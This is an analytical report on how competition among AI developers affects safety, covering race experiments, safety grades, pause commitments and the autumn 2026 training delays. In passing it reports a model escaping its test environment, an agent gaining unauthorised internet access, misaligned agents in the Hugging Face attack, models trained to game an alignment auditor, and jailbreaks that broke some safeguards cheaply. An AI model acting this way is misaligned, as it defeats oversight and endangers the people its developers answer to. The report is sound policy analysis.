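Competition can push developers to cut safety or reward them for improving it, depending largely on whom the safety protects. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions and reports honestly on its own work, so rivals compete to offer one. Customers have much less reason to pay for a safeguard that protects strangers, and a developer that adds one when its rivals don't may fall behind. Direct evidence that racing makes developers careless is limited, partly because nobody can observe the same company with and without rivals.

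### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and had each of them run an imaginary company racing against one other company. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. An Unsafe move was faster and earned more, but risked a setback that would wipe out all the player's earnings. For someone who chose Unsafe in every round, the risk reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The player who got furthest won 100 points, which were shared if there was a draw.

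A single Unsafe move can greatly raise a player's score. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, one Unsafe move in nine carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player averages about 99 points while the other gets less than 9. But if both players in this group choose Unsafe every time, each averages about 7.

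In the 60% group, two players who always choose Unsafe average about 27 points each, far below 59. In the 10% group, two such players average about 61 each, so neither has much reason to avoid Unsafe.

Both of the researchers' planned predictions failed. The 90% group was not significantly more careful than the 60% group, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. People did choose Unsafe more often in the 10% group than in the other two, but the researchers added that group after the first results surprised them.

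They then looked for other patterns with a logistic regression that estimated how different factors changed the odds of an Unsafe choice. They ran it with and without each player's first move as a factor.

| Factor | Coefficient without the first move | Coefficient with the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
| Each step the player was ahead | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |

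A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by e^0.607, or about 1.8, so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after an opponent's Unsafe move. The second coefficient, −0.296, means the same person would choose Unsafe about 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind.

The evidence about falling behind is weak. The coefficient applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round, and it is not statistically significant if the analysis leaves out the first move. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients add up to +0.17, so being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

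The link with the opponent's behaviour is stronger, but it also shrinks, to a coefficient of 0.282 (p = 0.057), in a different regression that allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking. The researchers had planned that regression in advance to study attitudes to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their figures don't isolate cause and effect, because each move depends on everything earlier in the race.

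### What the game can show about firms

The game makes it more plausible that people may take risks because a rival does, even if they have no particular taste for risk. It cannot show how much competition reduces safety, because every participant had a rival. Measuring that would require a comparison group that faced the same choices alone.

The game also has no way to reward care. Safe moves earn less in every round, no customer prefers a careful company, and no court or regulator penalises a careless one. The experiment therefore could not have detected whether competition rewards safety in real markets.

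Another difference is that only players who win or draw can suffer a setback, so someone who expects to lose risks nothing by choosing Unsafe. That could be one reason some players took more risks when they were behind. A real AI company that comes second can still lose customers, face lawsuits or cause a disaster.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with seven language models as players. The team included both researchers from the original experiment. In the first five rounds, the models' behaviour varied greatly.

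| Player | Share of Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People in the original experiment | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People also differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven typical patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

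An opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of Unsafe play for people and for Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, the strongest predictor was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk.

Small changes to the instructions could even reverse how a model's position in the race related to its choices. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33% of the time) than when it was leading (20%). But when the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often when it was leading (63%) than when it was last (50%).

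It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail with one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The larger models may have done better.

These results are therefore poor evidence about how companies behave. They would matter more if companies let AI agents make competitive decisions for them, since the choice of model could then affect how much risk a company takes.

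### How careful the companies are

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest recent comparison of real developers. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for two of the areas. "Current harms" includes safety test results, privacy and serious incidents, and "existential safety" covers preparation for losing control of very advanced AI.

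| Company | Overall grade | Change since winter 2025 | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | None | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | Down from C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | None | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | Up from D | D− | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D− | Down from D | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | None | C− | F |
| xAI | F | Down from D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | Down from D | D− | F |
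| Mistral | F | Not graded before | F | F |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. But these grades are the judgements of a panel chosen by a campaigning organisation, and they partly reflect how much each company discloses. Five companies answered the institute's survey, and the four that did not ranked lowest.

Tests of the models themselves also show large differences. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while breaking those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has the third-best overall score in the safety index, so a fairly good score for a company's practices does not guarantee that its safeguards work.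 *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports similarly wide differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

All these companies face strong competition, yet some are much more careful than others, so competition alone doesn't determine a company's level of safety. It could still lower safety at every company, and comparing them with each other would not reveal that.

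### Whether competition has lowered standards

In a 2019 summary of research by its own staff, OpenAI acknowledged that many companies believe they can't wait for safe systems because a rival might beat them to market.

Changes over time within a company are better evidence of this pressure than differences between companies. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. It also reports that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do, so these companies' own wording links the weaker promise to competition.

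Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models, and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. Competition is a plausible reason, but so are government pressure and a change of view about national security. Anthropic still kept some limits, and gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model.

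Shortened testing would be more direct evidence, but it is hard to interpret. A developer might test a model for only a week because a competitor is about to launch, because its tools have become faster, or because the model differs little from the last one. Identifying the effect of competition would require knowing how long the developer had planned to test and why it stopped. None of the safety index's 37 indicators is devoted to how long developers test.

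The index recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of using a new model internally before broad internal use begins, "rather than after", which suggests that OpenAI may have been doing so afterwards. Testing a model after employees have started using it widely saves time, but leaves any danger from internal use unexamined in the meantime. It is unclear whether rivals were the reason.

Release dates are also hard to interpret. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a July newsletter, covered new models from OpenAI, Meta and the company behind Grok. Launches could fall close together because companies time them against each other, or simply because several companies release models often. The US government also delayed the public release of OpenAI's model, GPT-5.6, despite the competition. It wanted time to assess what the model could do, so OpenAI first limited access to trusted partners.

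The longer delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 also show that companies sometimes wait even in a close race. But these delays followed serious incidents, when a quick release might have damaged the company's reputation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, was more pessimistic about the first half of the year, telling the Future of Life Institute that "the capabilities race has become more extreme".

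### The race to the top

Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic on the idea that a successful, careful company can make its rivals more careful. He calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and then spread them through something like market pressure, not to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

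Amodei describes several ways this could happen. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. Its published risk analyses can help the public oversee the industry. Rivals also have a reason to copy good practices, because these attract employees and sometimes customers and favourable media coverage.

Amodei's most specific example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

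Competition for researchers may spread safeguards that protect people other than the customer better than competition for sales does. An AI researcher can judge a technical safeguard that most customers would never notice, and may care about it even without benefiting from it. Such researchers are scarce, so companies have a selfish reason to satisfy them. But this pressure affects only companies that want the same researchers, and only practices that outsiders hear about. Candidates may also choose a company because it pays more, has more computing power or moves faster.

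Amodei's account is hard to check because he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. He also has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic's success is good for everyone. A race to the top works best when the careful company leads, but he admits that leading "also accelerates the field". The strategy reduces the danger only if the safety it spreads outweighs the time everyone loses for safety work.

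### Which practices have spread

Independent scrutiny from inside AI companies seems to be spreading. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has begun working with such evaluators. The White House accord on AI then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December the White House's AI task force had gone further and given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

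Anthropic's example may have helped by showing that a company could accept this kind of scrutiny and keep operating. But much of the pressure on rivals came from the government, which can set a deadline for every developer at once, rather than from competition for recruits or customers.

Safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a developer tests for and how it will respond, have become more common. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have one. The Future of Life Institute notes that the companies published fuller versions as American and European legal deadlines approached, and that some still lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. But four of these five companies have weakened their promises to pause even if rivals do not. Publishing a framework requires little sacrifice from a company, whereas pausing while rivals continue could make it fall behind.

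Technical safeguards have spread unevenly. Alongside its tests, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use. The developers of Grok and Gemini therefore didn't need to invent new methods to strengthen their weak safeguards. Cost, other priorities or difficulty adapting existing methods to their own models may have held them back.

### What the market rewards

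Rinehart argues that commercial pressure improves alignment, and his main evidence is that misalignment scores from Petri, the automated auditor, fell in 2025. He quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment at Anthropic, as saying that Petri is imperfect but has been extremely useful for the company's own alignment work.

Rinehart connects this with Aaron Wildavsky's argument that societies often cannot know in advance which measures will make them safer. They have to find out by trying things and correcting mistakes, and each correction makes the next one easier. On this view, stopping development because the next step might be dangerous also stops people from learning how to make it safe.

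The falling scores fit Rinehart's argument, but competition may not have caused them. Better research methods, or the developers' own worries about misalignment, could also have lowered them. Rinehart himself describes xAI as "a different story altogether", although it competes in the same market. Companies may also train their models to do well on this test without removing the problems it is supposed to detect. Learning from mistakes is a weak defence against the worst disasters, because it works only if people survive them.

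In the two-developer game at the start, each developer gains 20 points by going fast, whatever its rival does. Suppose customers prefer the careful developer whenever only one is careful. If this preference moves more than 20 points from the fast developer to the careful one, both developers do better by being careful. If it moves less, both still go fast.

How readily customers switch to a safer developer depends on how much its safeguards benefit them. Suppose a developer can add either of two safeguards, each costing $2 per customer. One saves the customer $5 in expected losses. The other saves the customer 10 cents but saves other people a total of $50. The developer can charge for the first safeguard and still attract customers. If it adds the second and raises its price by $2, customers who think only of themselves will go to a rival. Competition therefore encourages the first safeguard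 and discourages the second, although the second does about ten times as much good.

Many safeguards protect both users and outsiders. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake problem. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the people in the car, so drivers who pay for good brakes also protect pedestrians. Training an AI agent not to cheat on its tasks likewise protects both its users and outsiders. A filter that stops a model from helping to make biological weapons is more like a device that cleans a car's exhaust, since most of the benefit goes to other people.

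This is the main limit to Rinehart's argument and to the part of the race to the top that relies on customers. The market can produce a lot of alignment as a by-product of making useful systems, but developers have less reason to keep improving safety once the improvements mainly benefit outsiders.

The company grades fit this pattern. Seven of the nine companies did better on current harms than on existential safety, and the other two failed both. Users experience many current harms directly and sometimes sue over them, while no one can yet sue over a future loss of control. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. But the existential safety grades may instead be lower because the problem is harder or because the panel judged it more strictly.

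### When markets reward safety

The three authors of the 2019 paper, all then at OpenAI, set out what a market needs in order to reward safe products:

- Companies know how safe their own products are.
- Customers can find out too, either before they buy or by watching what goes wrong afterwards.
- Customers prefer safer products and act on that preference.
- Companies expect to be in business long enough for their reputation to matter.
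- A company bears the cost of the harm it causes, including harm to people who never bought its product.

AI developers don't fully meet the first condition. OpenAI, for example, was slow to connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. Askell and colleagues warned that overconfident companies may not realise anything is wrong, and so invest too little in safety even if their customers want more.

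Customers have better information about safety than in 2019, when Askell and colleagues expected it to be very limited. Besides FAR.AI's leaderboard, they now have a general safety index from Artificial Analysis, a company that already ranks models by ability. *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes how the company measures whether models refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. The company hopes the index will help people choose between models.

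Better safety information leads the market to reward safer models only if buyers care about the risks it covers. A bank might well choose a model that is less likely to leak its data, but it has little commercial reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help strangers make weapons, unless its regulators, insurers or customers demand it. A government that buys AI for its whole administration has more reason to pay for such refusals, because it is also responsible for the people an attack would hurt.

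Learning from failures works poorly when the first one could be irreversible. Askell and colleagues expected this problem to grow as AI became more capable and people relied on it for more important tasks. If a single advance puts one company far ahead, feedback from customers and courts may also arrive too late to influence its decisions.

How much developers gain by being first also matters. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that being first isn't always an advantage. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies suggest that this is often worth more than arriving first. If that holds for AI, developers lose less by taking their time, and a modest reward for safety might be enough to keep them from cutting it.

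Drug companies race to market because being early is valuable to them, as it is to AI developers, but they still do a lot of safety work. Askell and colleagues asked why they don't cut safety to the minimum. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, industry standards, liability and market forces together make companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Customers are only part of what rewards safety in this industry.

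The American chemical industry is a less successful case. A chemical plant's accidents and pollution harm its neighbours whether or not they buy its products, so customers have little reason to pay for the neighbours' protection. The industry tried to raise standards through a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that researchers generally consider it less successful than a similar nuclear power programme run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practices among their operators. They suggest that enforcement may explain the difference. The nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose meaningful penalties, while Responsible Care had no such backing.

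## What have developers promised to do if a rival is less careful?

AI developers have generally promised less as competition has grown. In 2018 OpenAI said it would stop competing with a careful rival and help it if that rival got close to AGI first. By 2026 several leading companies had either reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival was careless or dropped promises to pause alone. Anthropic and OpenAI still each delayed some training in the second half of 2026 without waiting for the other to agree.

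### Helping a careful rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would be worked out case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited this clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways it had tried to give itself the right incentives.

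Keeping this promise would remove one competitor from the race. Gan's model suggests that this would make the race safer, but the model does not include the computing power that the remaining developer would gain from its new partner.

The trigger may be met soon if Lifland and colleagues are right about when AI will outperform top experts, though their forecast covers every developer and not one particular project. The condition about the rival's values is harder to apply, because OpenAI decides which projects count as value-aligned. With OpenAI and Anthropic nearly tied, each could also argue that the other should step aside.

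It is unclear whether OpenAI's Charter promise to step aside still stands. Altman (2026) did not mention it when he set out OpenAI's approach in April in *Our principles*. He wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems "before proceeding further", which is a promise to collaborate but not to give way. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman did not say he was withdrawing the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that followed OpenAI's restructuring, also lists the promise as having survived the restructuring.

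### Relaxing safeguards when a rival does

OpenAI's safety framework covers the opposite case, a rival that is less careful. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, it must do so even during development. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing that, it would:

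- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update objected to this clause in particular. The conditions would at least require OpenAI to announce the change, but the company itself judges whether it has met them.

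In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

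### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic had made the strongest promise to hold back alone. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors continued would not help anyone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

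The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company said it would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that a policy with fewer fixed thresholds could let danger build slowly without setting off an alarm.

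Requiring Anthropic to be ahead makes some sense, because a leader can use up part of its lead without letting a more careless developer overtake it. But when the top developers are nearly level, it is easy to dispute who is leading, and Anthropic decides whether the condition applies.

In November 2026, Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This promise does not depend on what rivals do, but he did not say what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion.

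### Why a promise might depend on rivals

The two-developer game from the start of the report shows why a developer might prefer a conditional promise. If A promises to be careful whatever B does, B still gains 20 points by going fast. A then gets −10 points instead of the 10 it could have had by going fast too, and its sacrifice hasn't slowed B down.

Suppose A instead promises to be careful for as long as B is. If B goes fast, A will follow, and B will get 10 points instead of 50. B now has a reason to be careful, provided that A notices quickly enough. As a rough estimate, suppose B earns points at the 70-point rate until A reacts and at the 10-point rate afterwards. B then gains by going fast only if A takes more than two thirds of the race to react.

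A conditional promise can therefore protect safety better than an unconditional one, but only against a rival that would rather both developers be careful than race. If B is going to be careless anyway, A's threat won't change B's behavior. A gains 20 points by carrying it out, and everyone else is worse off. In the version of the game where the rest of the world loses 500 points for each fast developer, A's response raises that loss from 500 points to 1,000.

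One developer that dismisses the danger could release all the others from their promises. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it works better for some dangers than for others. A criminal who can already get help with a weapon from one company's model gains little from a second model that offers the same help. Loss of control is different because each developer's systems can fail separately. If a rival's model carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and OpenAI's would carry an independent 10% without safeguards, releasing both raises the total risk to 19%. So a rival's carelessness might justify a weaker filter against misuse, but it is a poor reason for a developer to keep less control over its own agents.

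Even when the risk is misuse, the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone. Suppose three companies block 99%, 95% and 60% of requests for help with weapons. The first two could drop to 61% and still block more than the third. The added risk might look small, since attackers would already be using the third company's model. But if the third company later improved to 99%, attackers could switch to one of the others, so its improvement would achieve little. Safeguards would stay weak unless all three companies agreed to improve together.

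### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI was already slowing down before Amodei called for it in September 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, described a narrower pause, in which OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It had already resumed some of that training, but its largest planned run was still on hold.

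Liu connects the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to signs that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was therefore responding to its own incident and framework, and did not make the pause conditional on what competitors did.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of the new precautions, took about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed.

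Some commenters on the announcement doubted the stated reason. They pointed out that outsiders could not check when a model was safe enough to resume training, and that a company could use "safety" to explain away a training run that was going badly. A shortage of computing power also makes motives harder to judge. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11 that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Around the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of capacity.

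OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent got out of a training environment and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that AI companies should slow the growth of capabilities without halting it. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, as it was helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do.

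He also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because he thought developers would have learned little from the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, because current models have many of the problems that researchers need to understand.

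His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

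Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. The plan fits the reasoning behind the February change. A company that lets evaluators in gives up some privacy and staff time but little of its lead, so it can go first. It could lose its lead by slowing down, so Amodei wanted rivals to slow down together.

The replies came within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes Grok, wrote that "Dario is right", although he had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

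Only Altman added a specific commitment, saying that OpenAI would have embedded evaluators too, which he called a "great idea" (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Within days, four consumers had used these public statements as the basis for a lawsuit alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

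Altman and Amodei both distinguished pacing AI development from stopping it. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but worried about a few organisations controlling AI. "Pacing" can mean anything from a few extra weeks of testing to a limit on how capable models may become, so two companies can endorse it without agreeing on how much to slow down.

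### What embedded evaluators can do

The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Evaluators are useful in a race mainly because they can make conditional promises easier to keep. They do this by reducing the secrecy that undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though they don't slow development by themselves.

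Outside researchers can find out things that a company's public statements do not reveal. In an early example, Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. Ortutay reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI assistance accounted for much of the increase. The estimated speedup came in the same year that Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

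In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators can restrain a company. He points out that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what their neighbours at Anthropic earn may hope to be hired there, and those paid equally well by the company's own funders are hardly independent. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

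METR's findings about Anthropic's acceleration are some evidence against the idea that METR will publish only what suits the company. The objection about authority still stands, because an evaluator that can describe a problem may be unable to stop it. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, even though outsiders would need it most then.

### The delayed training run

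On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training, the initial text-prediction stage, for its next frontier model from November to January. This departed from his September plan, which relied on coordinated action to slow development. According to Ortutay, Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was not good enough.

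The announcement affected less than some headlines suggested. EconoTimes points out in *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) that it covers pre-training but not the rest of Anthropic's research and development, and Rojas notes that customers can still use the current models. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

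Anthropic also reassigned more than 100 technical employees who had been making its models more capable. They came from teams working on reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models). The delay therefore did more than change a date, because those teams could otherwise have spent the six weeks preparing a better training run.

According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that aims to make later models more capable. If Anthropic finished such a model every ten weeks, its capability researchers would be without the newest one for a fifth of the time. They could still use older models, so their work would slow by less than a fifth.

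On the same day, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for deliberate choices about how capable superintelligence should become relative to humans. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do.

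Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They also wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that companies need shared rules so that careful ones are not left behind. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

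| Company | Public position in autumn 2026 | Known action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported pacing and proposed the three steps | Started work with embedded evaluators, delayed pre-training by at least six weeks, reassigned more than 100 technical employees |
| OpenAI | Supported pacing, promised embedded evaluators, proposed shared capability limits | Paused some training in August and September, held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
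| Google DeepMind | Hassabis called the direction correct | None announced in his reply |
| SpaceXAI | Musk wrote that Amodei was right | None announced in his reply |

These events provide little evidence that one company's restraint makes others slow down. OpenAI's August pause came before Amodei's first essay, and its September pause followed an incident of its own. Its clearest response to Anthropic was the promise about evaluators, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a delay. Anthropic announced the delay to the training run less than a week before December 5, so it is too early to judge the response.

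OpenAI and Anthropic also came close to an agreement to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Mutual testing would give each company some of the information it needs to make its own restraint depend on the other's.

### Does restraint serve the leader?

Several critics suspect that Anthropic's calls for caution are good for its business. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time. If the government required every company to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses, Anthropic's rivals would have to change more. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut.

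A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai makes a broader version of this criticism. It sees Anthropic's policy proposals, defence work and limits on military use as parts of a story about safety that strengthens the company's market position. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

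Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The November delay is better evidence than this general claim because it roughly meets Sacks's challenge. No law required the delay, and Anthropic accepted it without a matching delay from OpenAI or Google. It was also risky, because Anthropic's American rivals are usually no more than a few months away.

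The financial evidence is less clear. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss, although other news may have affected the price. A company that sells itself as trustworthy might gain from a short delay. OpenAI made a different sacrifice in September, when Altman said it would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Curry (2026) suggested in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* that this could give Anthropic more room for its own stock market debut, which went ahead in November.

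Whether a rule favours the leader also depends on what it requires. Compulsory audits are easiest for a company that already has them. A limit on capability restricts the leader first and lets followers catch up. A rule that slows every company equally could preserve the leader's position, though it might still make everyone safer.

The companies' motives matter most where the public has to rely on their word. Since February, Anthropic has had no general commitment to pause alone, so the November delay was voluntary and the company can end it. If its safety work is unfinished in January and a rival is about to overtake it, extending the delay would be much harder to explain as good marketing.

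## Could a careful developer protect everyone by staying ahead?

A careful developer could protect others if its lead gave it enough time to make its AI safe and then use that AI to defend them. Today's leads last only a few months. That may be long enough to help people fix their software before attackers get similar AI, but probably not to solve alignment for much more capable systems. Being ahead also doesn't stop a rival from building dangerous AI later, and the effort to stay ahead can make everyone hurry.

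### The case for a careful leader

Several companies and at least two countries have the chips, money and researchers to keep improving AI, so somebody will probably build very powerful systems whatever any one developer does. A careful developer that quits leaves the work to people who worry less about the risks. If it stays and leads, it can slow down at the most dangerous moments without anyone overtaking it, and it discovers new dangers before its rivals encounter them.

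Suppose that whoever builds powerful AI first determines the outcome. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful developer gets there first and 30% if its careless rival does. If the careful developer quits, the risk is 30%. If it stays and has an even chance of getting there first, the risk falls to 20% for everyone, and it doesn't have to persuade its rival to change.

The leader would also have the best AI, which it could use to look for weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, hospitals and power grids and help their owners fix them. It could use the AI for alignment research too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) expects that the developer of a sufficiently powerful AI could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Even 10,000 copies at the lower speed would do as much alignment research as 100,000 people.

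Another argument is geopolitical. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that if companies like Anthropic didn't build AI, they might leave it to authoritarian powers, which could use it against their own citizens or other countries.

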